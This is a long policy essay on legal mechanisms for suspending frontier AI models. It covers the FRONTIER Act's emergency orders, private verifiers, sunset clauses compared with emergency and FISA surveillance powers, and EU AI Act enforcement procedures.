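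The word "imminent" may not restrict the orders much either, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm would come years from now. Judges would probably try to read the word more strictly than that. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification of AI, evidently expects them to, since it complains that the government could intervene only once a catastrophe was imminent.

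The definition also affects Anthropic's main argument in June, that rival models could produce the same exploit as Fable. The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic could reply that the weapons category covers only help that isn't publicly available, and that help from a rival's public model is. A court would have to decide which phrase governs.

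### One model, day by day

Suppose a company, Larkfield, has released a model called Tarn. Government testers report that Tarn can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, and that an attack could easily cause more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary would normally have to warn Larkfield and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. She decides there is no time, and on day 0 she serves a provisional order with a written explanation of why she skipped the warning.

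The order takes effect at once. It must identify the model, describe what creates the risk, give the preliminary basis for acting and state the conditions for lifting the order. If Larkfield could remove the risk, for example with a better filter, the order must describe the fix. The Secretary can instead suspend only certain uses or users, or suspend Tarn only while it lacks a particular safeguard. Larkfield faces a penalty of up to $10 million for each day it disobeys, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

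Four congressional committees must receive a copy of the provisional order by day 3. The public might not learn of it, because the Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

Larkfield has ten days to request a hearing and does so on day 4. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by day 34. She bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. She must also give Larkfield all the information she relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. This would be a great improvement on the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic had to sue before it saw the department's records. Larkfield can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within fourteen days.

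Suppose she rules against Larkfield on day 34. The provisional order then lapses on day 41 unless she replaces it with a final order, which requires a full written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If she had not ruled by day 45, the provisional order would have ended, and she could not have issued a final order or repeated the provisional one on the same facts. Delay would therefore hurt the government, whereas under the old encryption rules it hurt the applicant.

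She issues the final order on day 40 and publishes it with redactions. Larkfield sues the next day in the federal district court in Washington, which has until day 51 to set a timetable. The judge must move quickly but has no deadline for ruling, and Tarn stays suspended in the meantime. The judge can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This is the ordinary test for agency decisions, though export controls are exempt from it. The loser can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

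The final order lapses on day 130. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, and Larkfield can challenge each one in court. She must also lift the order early if its stated conditions are met or the danger has passed. Expiry dates may not always restrain officials in practice, but nothing in Lutnick's June letter would have required him to review the evidence again.

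### The Secretary decides alone

The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but she appoints this person and does not need their agreement. She issues the provisional order, chooses the officer who conducts the hearing, rules on the challenge, issues the final order and decides whether to renew or lift it. She bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but this protects Larkfield less because she also decides whether she has met it.

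American agencies often combine these roles, and courts can correct the worst results. But one official's attitude would matter a great deal, and could lead to too little action as well as too much. Bullock (2026), writing about an earlier draft that also relied on the Commerce Department, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

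To tie the decision to evidence, the bill requires a technical assessment, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", and never for a provisional order. A Secretary who published a careful testing procedure would have to follow it before each finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them the Secretary could proceed with no technical assessment.

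The lack of published methods also weakens protection against favouritism. If the Secretary had published her methods, outsiders could check whether a rival's model would fail the test that Tarn failed. Without them, her written finding might give good reasons for suspending Tarn, but Larkfield might still not know why its competitors were untouched. Pettit's tough luck test requires an answer to that question, and nobody outside the government could give one for Fable in June. A short amendment requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a year, and to use them except in a real emergency, would fix most of this problem.

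### Forty-five days without a judge

Courts may review a provisional order only after the Secretary has issued a final one, so if she lifts the provisional order first or lets it lapse, no court will ever review it. The June ban lasted eighteen days, so a Secretary could impose the same ban under section 8 without a judge ever considering whether the evidence justified it. Under that section, Anthropic would have received reasons and a right to a hearing, but the ban might well have ended before the hearing.

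The bill makes one exception, for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. This does not seem to cover a developer's claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish it for criticising her. Judge Lin, who later found retaliation in the Pentagon dispute, suspended the government's measures within seventeen days. Under section 8, Larkfield might have to wait more than twice that long just to raise a retaliation claim.

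The same bar weakens the rule against repeated orders. The Secretary may issue a second provisional order if the facts are "materially different", and she might claim that every newly discovered jailbreak meets that test. If she was wrong, Larkfield would have trouble getting a court to rule so. It could cite a clause that lets developers sue over restrictions imposed outside section 8's rules, but the bar on reviewing provisional orders makes no exception for that clause.

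There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out at first. A judge may know almost nothing about the model in the first week, and if she wrongly suspended the order, a developer could publish the weights before anyone corrected her. The case is much weaker for a model like Fable, which stays on the company's own computers and which the company can switch off again within hours. Congress could let a judge decide within about ten days whether the Secretary has any real evidence, and leave the full review until later. Following *Freedman*, it could also make the Secretary, not the developer, start the case.

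Even after a final order, temporary relief might be hard to get. Courts can usually pause a government measure if it is probably unlawful and is doing serious harm. But under section 8, a judge may suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which seems to mean that Larkfield must prove the order is unlawful before it can get the pause it wants in order to argue its case.

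### Customers and the public

Section 8 gives its procedural rights to developers. A hospital that relies on Tarn has no right to be heard, to see the evidence or to ask for the order to be lifted. It might be able to sue once there is a final order, because the bill does not limit such lawsuits to developers and American law generally lets people challenge agency decisions that injure them. But for restrictions imposed outside section 8, the bill gives an express right to sue only to the developer.

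This would have mattered in June, when Legion sued and Anthropic did not. It is odd for a republican safeguard to depend on whether a corporation finds it convenient to challenge a ban, since republican theorists care about the people the ban affects.

People who want Tarn shut down have even fewer rights. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to. Members of the public can confidentially report a serious safety incident to the Under Secretary, who "may" review their reports but must review those from developers. This discretion falls short on the interest-tracking account, because a careless Secretary could ignore every warning without breaking the law. She would answer for it only to Congress and the president.

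### Whether the June order would still have been lawful

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed on that ground under another law would be unenforceable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes the clause as covering only restrictions based on that risk, so officials could still use other laws to restrict a model on other grounds.

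Lutnick's letter rested on other grounds, military intelligence and emerging technology, neither of which depends on 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, the government could have argued that the order had nothing to do with section 8.

Anthropic's best evidence against this would have been Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon, since help with such weapons is one of the bill's categories. The clause also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid it just by adding a second reason. But Anthropic would have had to prove that officials feared a catastrophe while denying that there was any danger. A court inclined to defer on national security would probably have accepted the letter's account.

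The clause therefore constrains officials most when they have the best reason to act. A Secretary who fears a mass-casualty attack has to give reasons, hold a hearing and let the order expire. If she has a vaguer worry about foreign users, she can send an is-informed letter with no expiry date and little prospect of review. Congress could close this gap by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of what it can do. Congress would then need an exception for ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a hostile army, and officials might try to interpret it too broadly.

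The clause would do even less about requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, which is broad enough to include an informal request made for a forbidden reason. But making such a request unenforceable changes little if nobody was going to enforce it. The developer would benefit only if the clause also removed the threat behind the request, but the government would still have its export powers.

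The emergency power and its limits would not apply to a model below the computing threshold. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, notes that better algorithms may let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computation. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If Anthropic trained Fable with fewer than 10^26 operations, section 8 would not have applied to the June order. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and add a test based on what a model can do.

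### Private verifiers

Outside emergencies, the bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether developers are managing catastrophic risks properly. A developer must hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules. King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the verification to judging whether the argument is any good.

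The verifier decides whether the company has reduced a model's risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. It has access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its review covers models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company must publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days.

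That is partly a technical question, but it is also about how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. Yet voters have very little say in the answer, because the verifier is accountable to an official two appointments removed from the president, and the developer chooses which licensed verifier to pay.

Another problem arises when developers pay their own auditors, as under an Illinois law. Bullock warns that these auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing could prevent this, because officials could write detailed conflict-of-interest rules and withdraw licences from auditors who do poor work. The FRONTIER Act contains such powers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer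 had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

King also expects competition to help, since no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Competition might drive out incompetent verifiers, but it could also drive out thorough ones, which could easily be slow and expensive. So the regime depends on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences, which the public has limited means of checking. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. An injured person could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

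The verifiers also have little power over developers. A developer must report what it has done, or intends to do, about a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives its opinion on whether this is enough. The bill penalises a company that fails to file the report or lies in it, but apparently not one that admits it will do nothing. Bullock found a similar problem in the earlier draft. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is near.

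If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. She does not have to act on the warning, and she can suspend a model without consulting its verifier. This seems to waste the knowledge of the best-informed outsider available. If the bill required her to get the verifier's opinion before the hearing, Larkfield and the public would have some evidence that did not come from the government or the company.

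### A kill switch and Amodei's proposals

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the act as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The FRONTIER Act punishes developers that disobey an order but does not specifically require them to keep the ability to carry it out.

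Lieu and Moran would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The government's response would range from a slowdown to a full shutdown, depending on the incident's severity. Consulting two senior officials with their own departments is a somewhat better check than consulting one's own appointee, though neither could block an order. The power would cover any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". This sounds broader than the FRONTIER Act's trigger, because a system can be capable of harm that is not imminent.

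Lieu presents the bill as a source of "clear authority and process" after the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law. For a republican, both were missing in June, and the value of the process depends on what it lets people challenge. The two bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law would authorise a shutdown on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer that received an order from one Secretary might argue that only the other could issue it.

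Dario Amodei wants powers that apply earlier. In an essay published days before the June letter, which Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed "unacceptable risks" according to a third-party assessment. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

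Section 8 already lets officials stop training, but only when the risk is imminent. Amodei's version would let them act sooner, which is an advantage if a model could be dangerous before anyone releases it. It would also let them act on weaker evidence, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer cannot easily prove that such a model would have been safe. This power would need stronger controls than section 8 provides.

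Unlike section 8, his June proposal makes an outside assessment part of the case for blocking a model. He probably means "arbitrary decisions" in the everyday sense of capricious ones, which an assessor could help prevent. To prevent arbitrary power in Pettit's sense, the law would also have to specify who chooses the assessor and what happens when an official ignores the assessment.

### Too weak or too strong

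In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt a model. But he objects that the developer, who profits from releasing a dangerous model, still makes the first decision to release it. His group also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission, because the Secretary, the verifiers and the courts all depend on information that a company's engineers will often have first.

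Carson's other main objection is to preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Carson says the states would lose these powers immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The earlier draft displaced a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. The new bill sets an expiry date for every emergency order but none for preemption.

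Other opponents think the federal government would take too much power from the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared. King notes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states also opposed that draft's preemption clause. The sponsors have since narrowed it, and King thinks a single national standard would spare companies from duplicate or contradictory rules.

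Sacks's complaint about long queues applies less to this bill, because a developer would not need approval before a release. Supporters of stricter regulation have also come to view it more favorably. King reports that Bullock, who had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

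## Sunset clauses: lessons from emergency and surveillance powers

The FRONTIER Act would set an expiry date for every emergency order but none for the Secretary's power to issue them. A developer could wait for one order to lapse and still be subject to the next. How much a sunset clause protects people therefore depends on whether it ends individual orders or the power to issue them.

A single order can expire, as the FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders would. An agency's power can expire while the rest of the statute stays in force, so officials might still collect test results but could no longer block a model. A whole statute can also expire, along with its duties and safeguards, but the government may still be able to act under an earlier order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed American agencies to collect foreigners' messages, expired on June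 12, 2026, but the collection continues because a court approved it in March for a year.

### Who has to act

Suppose Congress gives an AI licensing office a permanent power and most voters come to regret it. Congress can repeal the power, but the president, whose officials use it, can veto the repeal. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 67 of the 100 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives, so 34 senators are enough to preserve the power. If the power has an expiry date instead, its supporters have to win a vote in both chambers to renew it. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block renewal.

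The republican case for expiry is that it moves the burden of acting from the people who want a power ended to the people who want it kept. Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, can get it back by giving notice. She would have firmer control if Bob had to return the key every Sunday unless she told him to keep it, because she would get it back without first having to notice that something had gone wrong.

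The case for sunset clauses is strongest on the popular-control account, because a renewal vote gives citizens' representatives a regular chance to withdraw the power. On Lovett's procedural account, a permanent power under clear and effective rules is already non-arbitrary, so an expiry date adds little. On the interest-tracking account, an expiry date helps if the prospect of a vote makes officials behave better before it takes place. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) makes this claim about section 702, calling its expiry date a "self-imposed forcing function" that also gives the agencies a reason to obey the rules.

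### Emergencies that presidents renew

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop states of emergency from continuing after their causes had passed. A Senate committee had found four still in force, although Congress had known of only one. The committee warned that they gave the president enough power to "rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) describes the act's safeguards. The president must publish each declaration and name the powers he intends to use. An emergency ends after a year unless he extends it. Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, and under the original act the two chambers could end it without the president's agreement.

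Fifty-one emergencies were in force in March 2025, and the average one had lasted a decade. The oldest dated from 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets after militants took American diplomats hostage. It was still in force even though Iran had released the hostages in 1981.

A long emergency is not necessarily an abuse of power. All but eight of the 87 emergencies that presidents declared over 45 years imposed economic sanctions on foreigners, and a president may have good reasons to keep sanctions for a long time. But a policy that lasts more than forty years is hardly an emergency, and Congress could have put it in an ordinary statute.

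The annual expiry date has been a weak safeguard because the president who uses the powers also decides whether to renew them. On the first day of his second term, President Trump declared an emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that agencies have relied on the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind power. In January 2026, Trump extended the emergency for another year without further explanation.

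The six-monthly meetings failed because nothing happened if Congress skipped them. By Glass's count, Congress should have met more than ninety times. Before 2019, its members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president ended that emergency before a vote. In 1987, litigants argued that an emergency had lapsed because Congress had not held the meetings. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that Congress had given itself "the burden of acting affirmatively to end an emergency". Republican theorists would instead put the burden on those who want an emergency to continue.

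The Supreme Court removed the remaining safeguard in 1983, when it held in another case that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a resolution the president cannot veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 the House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. Congress first ended an emergency in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the one for COVID-19.

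Courts have provided only a partial check on emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the emergency statute he cited did not authorise them. But judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, and Diamond counts nearly 100 statutory powers that require only a declaration of emergency.

Presidents can also use emergency powers to get round a sunset clause in another law, so an expiry date controls officials only if they have no other power that does the same job. For most of the time between 1994 and 2018, the main export-control statute had expired, and presidents kept its rules in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. The Commerce Department's encryption rules, which Bernstein and Junger challenged in the late 1990s, rested on one of these emergencies. If Congress let an AI licensing law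 expire, a president might try to keep the licences in force in the same way.

### Section 215: a power that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order businesses to hand over records relevant to investigations of terrorism or spying. The section had an expiry date from the start, and Congress renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011. By the time of the later renewals, the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public did not know this until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents. Until then, voters could hardly hold their representatives to account for renewing the programme.

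Once the public knew about the programme, the expiry date mattered more, because the programme's defenders could not simply wait for people to lose interest. Section 215 lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress revived it only through the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and passed the House by 338–88 and the Senate by 67–32. Congress was also under pressure from an appeals court ruling in May that bulk collection was unlawful.

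Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020, and Congress has not revived it. The House had voted 278–136 for a renewal, and in May the Senate passed a different version by 80–16. Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. The FBI went back to an older, narrower power to obtain business records, except in investigations that had begun before the lapse. A sunset clause can therefore end a power that large majorities in both chambers want to keep in some form.

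### Section 702: renewal, reform and lapse

Section 702 lets the agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of targeted foreigners outside the United States. The surveillance court must approve the agencies' procedures every year, but they don't need a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in America, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

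Congress passed section 702 in 2008 and has attached a new expiry date at every renewal. The main votes were as follows.

| Year | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | Enacted until the end of 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Renewed for five years |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Renewed until the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Renewed for two years, after a four-month extension |
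| June 2026 | 198–218 | 47–52 | Attempts at an extension failed |

Changes to the law have usually come when Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 act required yearly training for FBI staff who search the data and tightened oversight of searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. It also barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target.

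The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Brookings reports that both the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general partly credited the 2024 act for the FBI's better compliance. The act cannot explain the whole fall, because the number had already dropped by about half in 2023. The approaching deadline may have contributed to that earlier drop, since the FBI knew that Congress would soon judge its behaviour.

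Renewal also gave the agencies' supporters a chance to widen the power. The 2024 act let the agencies use section 702 to investigate the international drug trade. It also greatly expanded the range of businesses they could compel to help, in response to a surveillance court ruling that one company fell outside the old definition. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *House passes 2-year extension of Section 702*, the House approved the broader definition by 236–186, while an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie.

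The deadline can work against reform. Fortune (2024) reported that the Senate began voting on final passage fifteen minutes before section 702 would have expired. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says in *FISA Section 702* that senators rejected amendments partly because they feared a lapse. An expiry date gives legislators little control if they would rather accept a bad renewal than risk a gap.

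In 2026 enough of them were willing to risk it. The administration wanted an eighteen-month renewal without changes, but privacy-minded conservatives held out for more. In late April the House passed a three-year version by 235–191. Matishak reports in *House approves spy program on second attempt, Senate fate murky* that House leaders had attached a permanent ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency to win votes. Senate leaders would not accept the ban, and Congress settled for a short extension until June.

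Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans, several of whom wanted a warrant requirement, joined nearly all the Democrats to block an extension on June 5. The House rejected another extension on June 11. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a longstanding supporter of section 702, said that giving Pulte access to the data was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

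This was an impressive use of a sunset clause, because Congress withheld a power from officials it did not trust without having to override a veto. But many of the Democrats objected to Pulte more than to the power, which republican theorists would say should have worried them under his predecessors too. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Pulte led the office only briefly and that Himes is again pushing for renewal.

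The lapse also did not stop the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and that companies must still comply with them. The surveillance court's approval reportedly runs until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the statute expired. After that, the agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

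The agencies may never reach that point. In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore section 702, and some senators hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes wants to act before the new Congress meets, because he expects the new members to pass "a very different 702". From a republican point of view, that is a good reason to wait, because voters have just chosen the Congress that would decide next year, and the outgoing one would be deciding in its place.

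### A seven-year AI programme

The clearest example of a sunset clause in an AI bill is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), who voted against extending section 702 in June, and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the bill in September 2025. It was still in committee in March 2026, when Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

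The bill would create a Department of Energy testing programme for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a covered model, even as a free download, unless they were complying with the programme. Breaking either rule would cost at least $1 million a day. Release would require participation but no particular test score, so this is a weaker permission requirement than a licence that officials can refuse because a model is dangerous. Officials would still have some power over release because they would decide what materials to request.

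The programme and the agency's power to run it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed them. This avoids the main weakness of the National Emergencies Act, because the Energy Secretary could not renew the programme herself. Seven years is longer than any extension Congress has given section 702, but voters would elect at least three new Houses of Representatives in that time.

The programme is also meant to lead to permanent federal oversight. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for that oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and update the plan every year. These plans could give Congress much better evidence for a renewal vote than it had for section 215 in 2011, if enough of the test results were public. But Congress might then adopt a licensing law with no expiry date, so the seven-year limit protects developers only from the pilot.

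U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) treats the computing threshold differently. The Secretary may propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the president could veto it. The Secretary therefore could not extend the programme to small developers on her own authority, which answers the worry that a licensing office might control its own threshold.

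However, this safeguard puts the burden on whoever wants to change the threshold, including people who want to keep it up to date. If algorithms became more efficient, the programme would miss some dangerous models until Congress acted. It could become nearly useless long before its seven years were up, without anyone voting to end it. One solution would be to let the Secretary lower the threshold for a year at a time, with each change lapsing unless Congress approved it.

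### Gaps and bargaining chips

The argument about burdens is less convincing when a law protects people from private power. If 41 senators blocked the renewal of an AI testing law, developers would again decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. The harm might also be permanent. Agencies can resume collecting messages after a six-month lapse, but nobody can recall a model's weights if a developer publishes them during one. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill partly for giving the government "situational awareness" of a fast-changing field, much of which the government would also lose if the law lapsed.

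Expiry could also give the industry bargaining power. In a renewal fight, the side that can best tolerate a lapse has the advantage. The intelligence agencies wanted to keep section 702, so privacy advocates could demand changes in return for their votes. With an AI law the positions would be reversed, because developers might be happy to see it end. Their allies in Congress could demand a higher computing threshold, or federal rules that displaced stricter state laws, in return for renewal. The digital-currency ban suggests that such demands could be unrelated to the law being renewed.

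Section 702 partly answers the worry about gaps. Congress had provided in advance for existing orders to outlast the statute, and the surveillance court had upheld a similar arrangement in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. An AI statute could likewise let an order against a dangerous model stay in force until the order's own expiry date. It could also provide a stricter fallback, like the individual court orders that the agencies would need after March 2027. If the Secretary's general power to suspend models lapsed, she could still ask a judge to suspend a specific model, but she would have to prove that it was dangerous. The public would keep some protection, and officials would have a good reason to seek renewal on terms that Congress could accept.

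The worry about bargaining chips is harder to answer. Companies can also lobby against a permanent law, and may find it easier to persuade an official not to enforce it than to defeat a renewal in public. But a renewal date gives them an extra opportunity, and they can prepare for it years ahead. The best reply is to let only some provisions expire. Powers to block or suspend a model should need regular renewal, because they are the most likely to let regulators dominate developers and their customers. Duties to test models and report incidents restrict people much less, and the public would lose a great deal if they lapsed by accident.

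If a federal law displaces state rules, it should stop doing so when its own protections end. The FRONTIER Act does not link the two. If a later Congress gave the Act's verification requirements an expiry date but left preemption permanent, states could not replace the federal safeguards after they lapsed.

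## The EU AI Act and bodies that hear complaints

The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are still proposals, but the European Union already has a law that lets officials take an AI model off the market. The directly elected European Parliament and ministers from the member governments passed this law, the AI Act, in 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act also creates several channels for advice and complaints outside the courts.

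Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model in Europe without a licence or any other permission, but it must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

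### What the Commission can order

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can also "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In practice this is an order, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The conditions for these requests seem to be reversed, because the more severe request has the looser condition. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Although the EU's general principle of proportionality should stop officials from withdrawing a model over a late form, Article 93 does not specify how dangerous a model must be to justify withdrawal.

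In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The matter must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and there must be prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. The rules set no expiry date for such an order, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse within 45 days. Where the AI Act has no procedural rights of its own, a passage of its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers those in an older EU regulation on product checks. That regulation requires officials to hear a company before they act, or soon afterwards if they cannot wait.

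The Commission wrote the emergency power itself, with the approval of a committee of national officials. Article 93 does not mention interim orders, so a developer might argue in court that Parliament never granted this power. The Commission could reply that if it may withdraw a model permanently, it may also block one temporarily. This is plausible, but a permanent withdrawal would usually follow a much fuller investigation.

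### From the first request to the appeal

Suppose Larkfield, the developer in the earlier example, sells Tarn in Europe, and the AI Office suspects that Larkfield never properly tested Tarn's hacking ability. The Office can investigate on its own initiative. It can also respond to a national authority or to a complaint from a company that builds on Tarn, according to the preamble excerpt in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*.

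The Office starts by asking for documents. The Commission can fine Larkfield for a misleading or incomplete answer, even if Tarn turns out to be harmless. It can then demand the model itself, including the weights, the source code and anything else Larkfield's employees can access. It can also make Larkfield switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

Larkfield may be able to settle. If it offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic also made commitments in June to get its models back, but the official who received them kept the right to reimpose the ban whenever "circumstances change". The Commission can also reopen a case, but only on grounds such as a broken commitment, misleading information or a significant change in the model's risks.

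If they do not settle, the Commission opens proceedings and sends Larkfield its preliminary findings. Larkfield cannot see the file until then. It receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by Larkfield can normally read the file without redactions, but they may not tell Larkfield what the hidden passages say. This is a sensible way to handle secret evidence, because someone on the developer's side can check it for mistakes. However, the internal documents of the Commission and of the scientific panel that advises it stay closed.

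Larkfield then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence in its April comments on a draft. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but three weeks is a short time to rebut months of testing.

The Commission has no deadline for its own decision. It can impose a fine up to five years after the infringement, and each request for information restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion. One with a turnover of €20 million could in theory have to pay €15 million, three quarters of its turnover, though the Commission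 must keep fines proportionate.

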